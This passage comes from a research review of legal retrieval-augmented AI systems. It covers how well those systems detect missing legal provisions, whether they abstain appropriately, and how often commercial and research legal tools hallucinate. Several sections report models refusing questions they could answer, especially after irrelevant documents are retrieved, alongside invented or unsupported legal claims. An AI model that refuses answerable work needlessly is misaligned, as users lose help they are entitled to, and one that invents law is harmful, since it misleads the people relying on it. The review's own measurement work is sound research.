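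Only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often when cases came with explicit rules for handling the evidence, a much weaker effect than in Colorado. One reason may be that the rules competed with other instructions, since each question carried about eight on matters such as format and tone. The comparison is also weak because the researchers didn't assign the rules at random, and only 69 cases lacked them, so it could have missed a difference of about ten points.

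Similar rules helped all 13 models report contradictions between documents. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas refusing requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

In one legal example, a first-time offender detained for five days for stealing goods worth less than 500 yuan asks whether "administrative reconsideration", a review by a government body, could lighten the penalty. The search returned 20 documents, but not the Administrative Reconsideration Law. One provision it did return lets a *court* change an obviously unfair penalty.

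The models had instructions to reply with a fixed sentence if the documents didn't directly answer the question. Qwen3-235B's standard version cited the court provision anyway, acknowledging that it applied to litigation but arguing that its "spirit" carried over. The reasoning version identified the missing law, but replied only that it could not directly answer the question from the existing materials. This reply followed the instructions but didn't tell the user which law to look for. Instructing the models to name the missing law would have produced a more useful reply.

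### When the checklist comes from incomplete law

SPEC would have trouble with the same case because it builds its checklist from the law it retrieves. A checklist drawn from those 20 documents might include the test for an unfair penalty but omit the reconsideration law. Every item could look satisfied, and SPEC would decide the case with an answer that appeared better supported than a guess.

When a provision cross-references another article, the checklist can include that reference. For the windowless floor, the first agent could list "floor area, as measured under Article 119". But the second agent compares requirements with the facts of the case, so it might mark this one as satisfied because the petitioner stated an area of 1,015 square metres. To catch the missing definition, the procedure would also need to check whether the prompt contains the text that defines each requirement.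 This check would be simple to add, but no one seems to have tested it on legal questions.

A checklist wouldn't have found a hidden gap such as the exception for nuclear plants, because it can include such an exception only if the model generates it independently. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method that first has a model list several things that might be missing, then checks the text for them.

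## Can a system detect missing law before it answers?

A separate check can catch some incomplete searches before the user sees an answer, but the checks tested so far either miss many or block some good answers. A check that reads only the retrieved text can't find an exception that the text doesn't mention. Most of the evidence again comes from general-knowledge questions.

### A second model judges the context

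Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it makes some plausible answer possible. Their *autorater*, a language model, reads the question and the context and labels the context sufficient or insufficient. It doesn't need the right answer, so a system can run it on a real user's question. Sufficient context has to supply every step in the reasoning, so a text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born.

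The researchers labelled 115 general-knowledge examples by hand, choosing difficult ones in which the context often named the right person but left out the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched 93 per cent of their labels when its prompt included a worked example, and 87 per cent without one.

Abstaining on every "insufficient" label would discard the many correct answers that models give from memory. The researchers therefore combined the label with the answering model's own confidence:

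$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{confidence} + w_2 \cdot \text{sufficient}\right).$$

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, and the weights are fitted to questions with known answers. The system abstains when the score falls below a threshold that the developer chooses. A model that is 70 per cent confident might answer only when the context is sufficient.

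The researchers report that this raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2 to 10 per cent, compared with abstaining equally often based on confidence alone. But on one difficult dataset, where Gemma 27B answered only 18.4 per cent of questions correctly, the label received a weight of zero and made no difference.

This score rewards correct answers whatever their source, so a confident answer from memory can pass even when the context is insufficient. A legal AI system that is supposed to rely on retrieved law would have to withhold an answer whenever the context is labeled insufficient, even if the model is confident.

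The cheaper judge the researchers used for this method has another weakness when applied to law. It splits the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole context if any one piece is sufficient. If the fire decree and Article 119 fell into different pieces, neither piece would be sufficient alone, and the judge would reject a complete context.

### On topic but insufficient

A search returns its closest matches even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, distinguish three ways in which relevant passages can fall short, and each has a legal parallel:

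- Part of the question has no support. The fire decree gives the one-thirtieth test but not the method of measurement.
- The passages are on topic but offer no answer. Article 7 of the draft decree mentions both windowless floors and floor area, but defines neither.
- The answer is spread over several passages, so a check that reads them one at a time can't tell whether the set is complete.

Models detect missing law less reliably when the retrieved text looks relevant. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about Victorian criminal law without giving them the passage that answered each question. The models correctly declined to answer 95 per cent of the time when the other passages were random, but only about 74 per cent when a keyword or embedding search had chosen them, as happens in real legal search.

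Two recent designs let a judge report more than a yes or no. *CLADE* (2026) points out that a passage can narrow down an answer without settling it, and that Joren and colleagues count all such passages as insufficient. The fire decree is one such passage, since it cites the exact article to look up. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) lists the missing items whenever it finds a context insufficient. A list that includes "how to measure floor area" could guide another search or go straight into a partial answer.

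### A newer detector and what it blocks

Chen and colleagues built a detector called RINSE. It adds up three scores, one for each kind of shortfall. The first measures whether some passage covers each part of the question, and the second measures whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. For the third, a small language model reads the best five passages together, and RINSE uses the model's internal state to estimate whether they are enough to answer the question.

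They tested RINSE on pairs of examples, one with sufficient evidence and one without. The result is the share of pairs in which the sufficient example scores higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 across six general datasets, compared with 0.784 for Joren and colleagues' prompt run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

For a judge that gives only yes-or-no labels, this measure equals the average share of labels it gets right, so GPT-6 Luna was right about 78 per cent of the time. That is well below the 93 per cent that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached on the original 115 examples. Chen and colleagues' pairs are probably harder, because the researchers tried to remove clues that give the answer away. In one dataset, counting the words shared by the question and the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (0.993). The same method scored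 only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

Although RINSE produced a good ranking, it was only modestly effective as a filter. When the researchers placed it in front of 12 small and medium-sized models, the share of questions the models answered despite insufficient evidence fell from 63.6 to 51.1 per cent. The share they answered when the evidence was sufficient also fell, from 86.1 to 78.3 per cent.

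With equal numbers of questions with sufficient and insufficient context, the filter prevents about 12 unsupported answers per hundred insufficient contexts and blocks about eight supportable answers per hundred sufficient ones. If nine in ten searches returned sufficient context, it would block between five and six supportable answers for every unsupported one it prevented. RINSE takes only 36.5 milliseconds per question, so a developer could use it to trigger a second search instead of a refusal.

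### When is a refusal a mistake?

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant documents can make a model refuse questions it could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, refused none of these questions when it had no documents. It refused 35.5 per cent of them when given ten irrelevant documents, but none when one of the ten was relevant.

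Irrelevant documents also made confidence less reliable. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and used the level of agreement among them as the model's confidence. On English questions, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (the Brier score) was 0.026 when one of ten documents was relevant and 0.192 when none was. Any method that relies on confidence is therefore likely to work worst after a failed search, which is when it would be most useful.

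Training the model to refuse had mixed effects. One method taught it to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, without showing it documents. When given ten irrelevant documents, the trained model refused 67.8 per cent of the questions it should have answered. A version trained with irrelevant documents in the prompt refused only 27.0 per cent of them, but it also began to refuse when a relevant document was present, and its overall accuracy in those cases fell from 86.3 to 78.7 per cent.

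As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. The model answers if it seems able to answer correctly or if the documents make it more certain. Otherwise, it abstains when its uncertainty passes a threshold. For the second trained model, needless refusals fell from 46.2 per cent with one threshold for all cases to 17.6 per cent with this method.

These refusals would count as correct abstentions under Chae and colleagues' fire-safety test, so the remedy suits a general assistant better than a legal system that must cite retrieved law.

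### What a judge can't see in the text

A judge that reads only the question and the context can apply its standard correctly and still miss an exception that the context omits, such as the one for nuclear plants. The fire decree and Article 119 together give a plausible answer, so the context would count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

The instructions in *S2G-RAG* require the judge to base its decision only on the context, even if it learned the answer in training. This is a sensible guard against answers from memory, but it also discourages the judge from using what it may have learned about an exception.

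Outdated law can create the same problem. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2027) includes a question about a Chinese municipal guideline from 2023 that expired in May 2025, after which a separate 2024 document governed. If a search returned only the guideline, and its text didn't give the expiry date, a judge would have no basis for rejecting it. Wang and colleagues' system records which document replaced which, separately from the documents. Both systems they tested answered this question correctly, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

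### Teaching a model to score legal answers

A *reward model* gives a draft answer a numerical score. Developers can use the scores to train another model or to choose among several drafts. Because it needs a draft, a reward model runs later than a sufficiency judge, but it can still run before the user sees anything.

Franzone and colleagues built theirs from the 100 questions in Butler and Butler's test of Victorian criminal law, each of which comes with a supporting passage and a reference answer:

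1. They made six contexts for each question, each with ten passages. Three included the supporting passage. The other three left it out, along with every passage from the same part of the source book, so that a neighbouring section couldn't supply the answer. The remaining passages came from random selection, keyword search or embedding search.
2. Four open-weight models answered every question in every context, which produced 2,400 responses.
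3. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each response as an attempted answer, an abstention or unusable. It then labelled the attempted answers for support in the context, correctness and completeness.
4. The researchers compared the responses to each question and context in pairs. Without the supporting passage, an abstention beat any attempted answer. With it, an attempted answer beat an abstention, and better support, correctness and completeness broke ties in that order.

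This left 1,220 pairs with a clear winner. In 610 of them, an answer beat a needless abstention, and in 347 a correct abstention beat an unsupported answer. No lawyer checked the labels. Three other models labelled the same responses, and their labels gave the same winner in 91.7 per cent of the pairs.

The labelling prompt counts a response as an attempt if it gives a substantive answer, even when it also notes that the context is insufficient. A useful partial answer could therefore score worse than a bare refusal.

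They also reward some risky inferences from what a passage omits. To the question of whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, the preferred response is no, because the passage permits the court to excuse a juror but doesn't require it. That answer would be wrong if a passage outside the context imposed a duty.

### Does the reward model prefer the right abstentions?

The score for the legal test is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of a response $r$, given the prompt, context and question $\mathbf{p}$:

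$$\ell(\mathbf{p}, r) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t \mid \mathbf{p}, r_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The reward model is right about a pair when the better response gets the higher score. Franzone and colleagues trained their models with *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Merely training a model to imitate the better responses helped far less.

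ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark that also supplied some of the training pairs, provides the clearest evidence on both types of error. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs each model judged correctly before and after training.

| Model | Should answer: before | After | Should abstain: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74.4 | 93.0 | 30.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 93.0 | 93.0 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
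| SFR-8B | 88.6 | 93.2 | 32.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8 | 93.2 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Phi4-mini | 81.8 | 90.9 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 90.5 | 92.9 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

Every model got better at preferring a correct abstention, and none became more likely to prefer a needless one. Each percentage comes from only about 50 pairs, so chance could explain the smaller changes, but not Ministral's gain of 48 points.

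Training also raised the share of legal pairs that Ministral-8B judged correctly from 59.3 to 84.9 per cent, but training on the original legal pairs alone added only 2.6 points. The large gains appeared after the researchers rewrote many responses to make the two sides of each pair similar in length, because abstentions were typically about a tenth as long as answers.

In the legal test pairs where a good answer had beaten a needless refusal, the rewriting prompt replaced the refusal with a confident answer that ignored the context. Those pairs now test whether the reward model scores a supported answer above an unsupported one, and no longer test whether it wrongly scores a refusal above a good answer. The same small model wrote the replacements for both training and testing, so the reward model may have learned to recognise that model's style.

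Tests on American law don't show whether a system can detect missing law, because every question came with the relevant text. After training, Ministral's accuracy on 500 of Zheng and colleagues' housing-law questions rose from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. Before training, it had chosen "yes" almost every time.

Franzone and colleagues tested only whether their reward models pick the better of two responses. They didn't use the models to train or filter a legal question-answering system, so we don't know whether doing so would make such a system better at abstaining when it should.

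### An instruction and a gate together

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combines an instruction to abstain with a gate outside the model. The gate uses three measures, each between 0 and 1: how often three sampled answers agree ($A$), how little the answer changes when the question is rephrased ($P$), and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the context ($C$). It blocks the answer when

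$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55.$$

The combined system abstains if either the model or the gate abstains. The main test had 50 handmade questions, ten each for sufficient context, missing context, conflicting sources, related text without the answer, and pressure to answer anyway. The table shows how often three older OpenAI models answered when they should have abstained, as a percentage of all 50 questions.

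| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

The instruction alone eliminated hallucinations for two of the three models, and adding the gate prevented one more error for the third, although the study concludes that near-zero hallucination required both safeguards. The gate's benefit was clearer in a second test of 100 questions with no context. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction only 62 per cent of the time, and the gate raised this to 100 per cent. The gate may therefore be useful mainly for models that follow instructions poorly. It can't undo needless abstentions, so those caused by the instruction remained in the combined system.

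When sources conflicted, the gate alone let through 70 per cent of the GPT-4o models' answers. The models kept to one source, so their answers were consistent and used words from the context. An answer based on the apartment rule would probably pass for the same reason. The agreement gates described earlier have a similar weakness. This design also takes a lot of computation, since the full system needs about 22 model calls per question.

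### Partial answers in a deployed system

Wang and colleagues describe DeepKnown, a commercial system that staff at Chinese public-service counters use to answer questions about official notices, fee schedules and similar documents. Before the model writes anything, the system uses explicit rules to remove documents that are out of date or don't apply to the user's region, category or date. If the remaining evidence isn't enough to answer the question, the system is meant to state what is missing.

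The researchers compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions, using the same collection of about 73,000 documents. For 13 questions, the documents supported only part of the answer, and a good response had to separate that part from the rest. DeepKnown got full credit on 11 of these and Google's service on six. Both got partial credit on the others.

Thirteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the two products differ in their models and search methods as well as their rules. DeepKnown's developers also wrote the benchmark. Still, the result suggests that a working system can give partial answers reliably, at least when its designers build it to do so.

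The test is weaker evidence about complete abstention, because the researchers drew all 200 questions from the answerable part of a larger set. DeepKnown never scored zero, so it didn't refuse any of them outright. GPT-5.5 graded each answer by the share of expected points it covered, a method that may not penalise invented additions.

Filtering can also create the gap it is meant to prevent, because the rules may remove a document that the answer needs if DeepKnown has recorded the wrong date or region for it. To reduce this risk, the developers exclude documents only when they are confident of these details, and relax the filters one at a time when too little evidence remains.

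### Following the cross-references

A simpler check would look for provisions that the retrieved text cites but the prompt doesn't contain. A program would extract each reference, identify the law and article, and search the prompt for that provision. It would fetch anything missing, or flag it if the collection had no copy. No published test seems to have measured whether this improves abstention on legal questions, so the case for it is an inference from related work.

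Programs can already find most references. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) uses automatic detection to build search tests from Danish and Polish law. In French tax decisions, 98 to 99 per cent of the links made by Cymbler and colleagues' extraction program were correct. But the program found only 83 to 93 per cent of the cited articles in three sets of decisions, and 39 per cent in a fourth, noisier set. When a program misses a reference, a check that relies on it can't detect that the cited text is missing.

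Working out what a reference points to can be harder. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) found that 48,649 of 67,868 citations in a set of legal answers didn't name the law they cited, although the surrounding text was enough to identify it for 92 per cent of those. *Bundesrecht* (2026) tested a program that links German citations to the statutory text. Its errors included miscounting sentences around a list and returning a broader provision than the one cited. Such errors matter less here, because the check is mainly for whether the right article is present.

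The check should work well for the windowless floor because the fire decree names Article 119. The system can fetch the article, or tell the petitioner that how the corridor is treated depends on a text it doesn't have.

The check would fail if the search returned only Article 7 of the draft decree, because the cross-reference for "floor area" is in Article 2. Developers would have to attach definitions to the provisions that use them, as STARA does.

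False alarms are a bigger worry, because statutes cite many provisions that a given question doesn't need. In Chae and colleagues' test, following a citation usually led to an unneeded document. A system that abstained at every missing reference would therefore refuse far too often. Instead, the flag should make the system search for the cited text and then judge whether the answer depends on it. Structure-aware reranking also follows citations, but only to reorder results, so it gives no warning when a cited provision is missing from the prompt.

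The check can't find the exception for nuclear plants, because neither provision cites the guideline it comes from. The check would pass the context, and a user who saw that result might trust the wrong answer more.

An index of every document that cites the fire decree might help, since it would include the guideline if the guideline names the decree. The collection would have to contain administrative guidelines as well as statutes, and someone would still have to pick out the one exception from everything else in the index.

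## Do legal research tools in use fail in the same way?

Like the models in the controlled experiments, legal research tools state rules that don't exist and cite real authorities that don't support the point. But their published error rates combine failed searches, misread documents and poor reasoning, so we can't tell from them how often a missing provision causes these errors.

### Three commercial tools in 2024

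In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three RAG tools for American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't favour questions on which the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the court or the date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

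The researchers tested Westlaw's tool in May 2024 and the other two in March and April. The products may have changed in the more than two years since then, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study. Tools from both companies still made many errors in Afane and colleagues' 2026 comparison on LaborBench, but that test scored yes-or-no answers, so its results can't be used to update the rates below.

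People with legal expertise put each answer into one of three classes:

- **accurate**: correct, with citations that support it;
- **incomplete**: a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer without citations;
- **hallucinated**: containing a false statement, or citing a source that doesn't support the claim.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
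| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over one in six |

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, and they don't offer these figures as the error rate in ordinary legal work.

### A low rate can come from answering less

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21 per cent of cases, Westlaw in 44 per cent and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate, like Jev's in the CaseHOLD test, looks good mainly because the tool answered so little.

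The likely reason is that Ask Practical Law AI has a small collection. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, while the other two tools search cases and statutes. Many of the questions were probably about law that those articles didn't cover, and declining to answer them was the right response.

The study counts such a reply as incomplete, but it also counts refusals as incomplete when the tool has found the answer. The incomplete column therefore combines correct abstentions, false abstentions, and true answers that lack a citation.

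### Failed searches and misread cases

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and suggest what went wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
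|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply (for example, wrong court or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives a rough estimate of how many hallucinated answers each type of error contributed to. For every 100 questions, failed searches contributed to six to eight hallucinated answers in each of the three tools. Reasoning errors contributed to about five for Lexis+ AI and 20 for Westlaw, so Westlaw's higher rate seems to come mostly from reasoning errors. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

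In one failed search involving the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. In another answer, it presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the decision that struck it down. A better search wouldn't have helped there, because the tool had already found the right case.

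Many errors are harder to trace. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. The tool shows which documents it retrieved but not which passages it gave the model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the passages left out the key information or the model failed to use it.

Westlaw's tool may hide the source of some errors. It sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses those to overruled decisions. If so, the uncited rule would look to a reader like something the model recalled from training, even though it came from a retrieved document.

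### Eight systems with a visible search

Researchers who build their own systems can see what the search returned. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied eight such systems, which combine two search methods with four language models. Each system retrieved ten 600-token passages per question, either by keyword (BM25) or with the embedding model E5-Mistral.

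The 317 questions come from Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote them and one legal expert checked them. 149 are in English and cover the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 are in French and cover Luxembourg's civil code.

A program split each answer into single factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. In the table, "found" is the percentage of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages supported, "claims" is the percentage of the system's claims that were hallucinated, and "answers" is the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

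| Model and search | GDPR: found | Claims | Answers | Civil code: found | Claims | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 82.9 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 65.1 | 17.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, E5 | 65.7 | 9.5 | 48.3 | 80.0 | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, BM25 | 82.7 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 64.7 | 16.4 | 41.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, E5 | 66.6 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 80.6 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 82.2 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 90.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
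| GPT-4, E5 | 65.4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 86.1 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 90.8 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5, E5 | 65.4 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 79.3 | 4.9 | 22.0 |

Missing text seems to matter. We can compare the two searches for each model on each body of law, which gives eight comparisons. In seven, the model hallucinated a higher share of its claims when using the search that found less of the answer, though in one of those seven the difference was only 0.1 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two searches also differ in how much irrelevant text they return.

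The models are harder to compare with each other. On the civil code, BM25 found about 65 per cent of the needed claims when Llama or Mixtral wrote the answers, but more than 90 per cent when GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. Keyword search results shouldn't depend on which model receives them, so the weaker models were apparently given worse material. That probably explains part of the gap between Llama's 45.8 per cent and GPT-5's 8.3 per cent.

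Answer length also affects how these rates compare. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 and GPT-4 with E5 both had at least one hallucinated claim in 20.1 per cent of answers. But GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer and GPT-4 about seven, so each GPT-5 claim was half as likely to be hallucinated.

The definition also excludes two errors that a legal user would care about. A rule that the model recalled from memory doesn't count as a hallucination if the reference answer happens to contain it. A false claim that follows from the wrong provision doesn't count either if the search returned that provision, so a system that measured the windowless floor by the apartment rule could have a hallucination rate of zero.

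### Unsupported and contradicted claims

An unsupported claim may still be true, so Das and colleagues also report the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicts, which ranged from 5.3 to 27.9 per cent.

On the civil code, the stricter rate is higher than the rate for all hallucinated claims in four of the eight systems. For GPT-5 with BM25, it is 16.6 per cent, against 8.3 for all hallucinated claims. The claims it counts therefore can't all be among the hallucinated ones. Perhaps some claims followed from a retrieved passage but conflicted with the reference answer, so they would count towards the stricter rate but not as hallucinated. Whatever the reason, subtracting one rate from the other doesn't give the share of answers that are merely unsupported.

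The stricter rate is also unreliable because the checking program is bad at detecting contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its labels with the legal expert's. The expert considered seven GDPR claims contradicted. The program found one of them and wrongly labelled about 37 others as contradicted. On the civil code, it found eight of 24.

A second set of 142 questions, handwritten by another legal expert, gives another reason for caution. Das and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their main trends, and Llama again did worst overall. But GPT-5 with BM25, the best system on the civil code in the first test, hallucinated in 33.8 per cent of answers, up from 8.3 per cent. GPT-4 with BM25 hallucinated in only 9.9 per cent.

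### False premises and the asker's expertise

Some users ask about rules that don't exist. One question in the benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. Many systems answered as if it did.

The first set of questions has only 13 false premises, too few to support firm conclusions. The handwritten set has more. All six systems tested hallucinated more often on false premises than on general research questions about the GDPR, and four of the six did so on the civil code. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 had a hallucination rate of 30.8 per cent on false premises and 15.6 per cent on general research questions.

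Magesh and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy highest on false-premise questions. One such question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. Such an absurd premise is easier to reject than a plausible registry requirement.

A plausible false premise resembles a hidden gap because ten retrieved passages that don't mention a registry can't show whether the GDPR has no registry rule or the search missed it.

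The effect of the asker's expertise is less clear than Das and colleagues suggest. Each question in the first set has a label for who might ask it: a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert. In the researchers' own figures, citizens' questions had lower hallucination rates than experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons, yet they conclude that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations than the others.

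There were large exceptions. With BM25 search on the civil code, Llama hallucinated in 80 per cent of answers to citizens and 26 per cent of answers to experts, while GPT-5 hallucinated in 3 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. Citizens' questions in this set tend to ask for simple facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Because GPT-4 wrote them, they don't show what happens when a real tenant leaves out an important detail.

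### Agents that search several times

An agent can read its search results and search again, so it may fill a gap that a single search leaves. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agent setups on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Depending on the setup, between 89.0 and 98.7 per cent of runs contained at least one hallucination, with Gemini 3.1 Pro doing best.

These rates are so high partly because the study defines hallucination broadly. Its 27 types include invented statutes, omitted facts, skipped steps and citations to the wrong paragraph, and a run counts as hallucinated if it contains a single error of any type. The researchers also selected hard questions, keeping a closed-ended question only if six models had all failed it in each of four attempts.

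A language model judged every step of each run against a checklist that another model had drafted and legal experts had reviewed. The judge separated errors about the law from errors in the agent's procedure, such as misreading a search result or concluding too early. Between 46 and 93 per cent of runs had a procedural error, depending on the setup. The share with an error about the law varied much less, from 87.5 to 94.4 per cent.

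In the study, when an agent got a closed-ended question right, its reasoning still contained an error about the law 68 per cent of the time, on average, and a procedural error 37 per cent of the time. A test that scores only final answers would miss these errors, which matter in legal work because a lawyer has to give a court the reasoning as well as the result.

None of the 27 types records whether the search returned everything the answer needed. "Exception omission", for example, covers both an agent that never found the exception and one that read it and ignored it. Zhou and colleagues also found that wrong deadlines and wrong appeal routes occurred together 2.8 times as often as expected by chance, and they suspect a shared cause. Both errors could result from one missing procedural provision, or from misunderstanding a provision that the agent had read.

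### Cases that reach the courts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI. The list had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. The growth could reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by courts, or both. Opponents and judges can spot a case that doesn't exist more easily than a real case that doesn't support the argument, so the count probably underrepresents the second kind, which Charlotin records as "misrepresented".

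Most entries don't identify the tool. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and 466 of them list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Roughly 30 to 40 name a product for lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court didn't determine which had produced the errors. Even when a court identifies the tool, it rarely needs to establish what the search returned.

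### What a study would have to log

A wrong answer from a deployed tool can have several causes, and the answer alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Suppose a tool tells the petitioner with the open-air corridor to measure the floor to the inner walls. Its collection may lack Article 119 or hold only an old version. The search may have missed the article, or found it and then cut the relevant passage to save space. Or the model may have had the full text and misread it.

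To distinguish these causes, a study would have to record, for each question:

1. the provisions needed on the relevant date, according to a legal expert who also looks for exceptions that no other provision mentions;
2. whether the collection contains each one, in the right version;
3. every search the system made and everything it returned;
4. the exact text the model received;
5. whether each claim in the answer agrees with that text, and separately whether it agrees with the law;
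6. whether the system abstained, and what it said was missing.

From these records, researchers could see where the provision was lost, but not whether its absence caused the error. To test that, they would have to add the missing provision, change nothing else and run the model again several times. If the tool still answered with the inner walls when Article 119 was in its context, a better search wouldn't have been enough to prevent the error. They could also remove a provision from complete contexts to see how often a correct answer turns into an invented one.

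Only the vendors can do all this for commercial tools. An outsider could paste Article 119 into the question and ask again, but the longer question might also change the search results.

Das and colleagues already have much of the data needed to compare hallucination rates after complete and incomplete searches. They measure how much of each reference answer the search found, but they report averages for each system. They could make the comparison without running new queries by splitting the answers according to whether the search found the whole reference answer.
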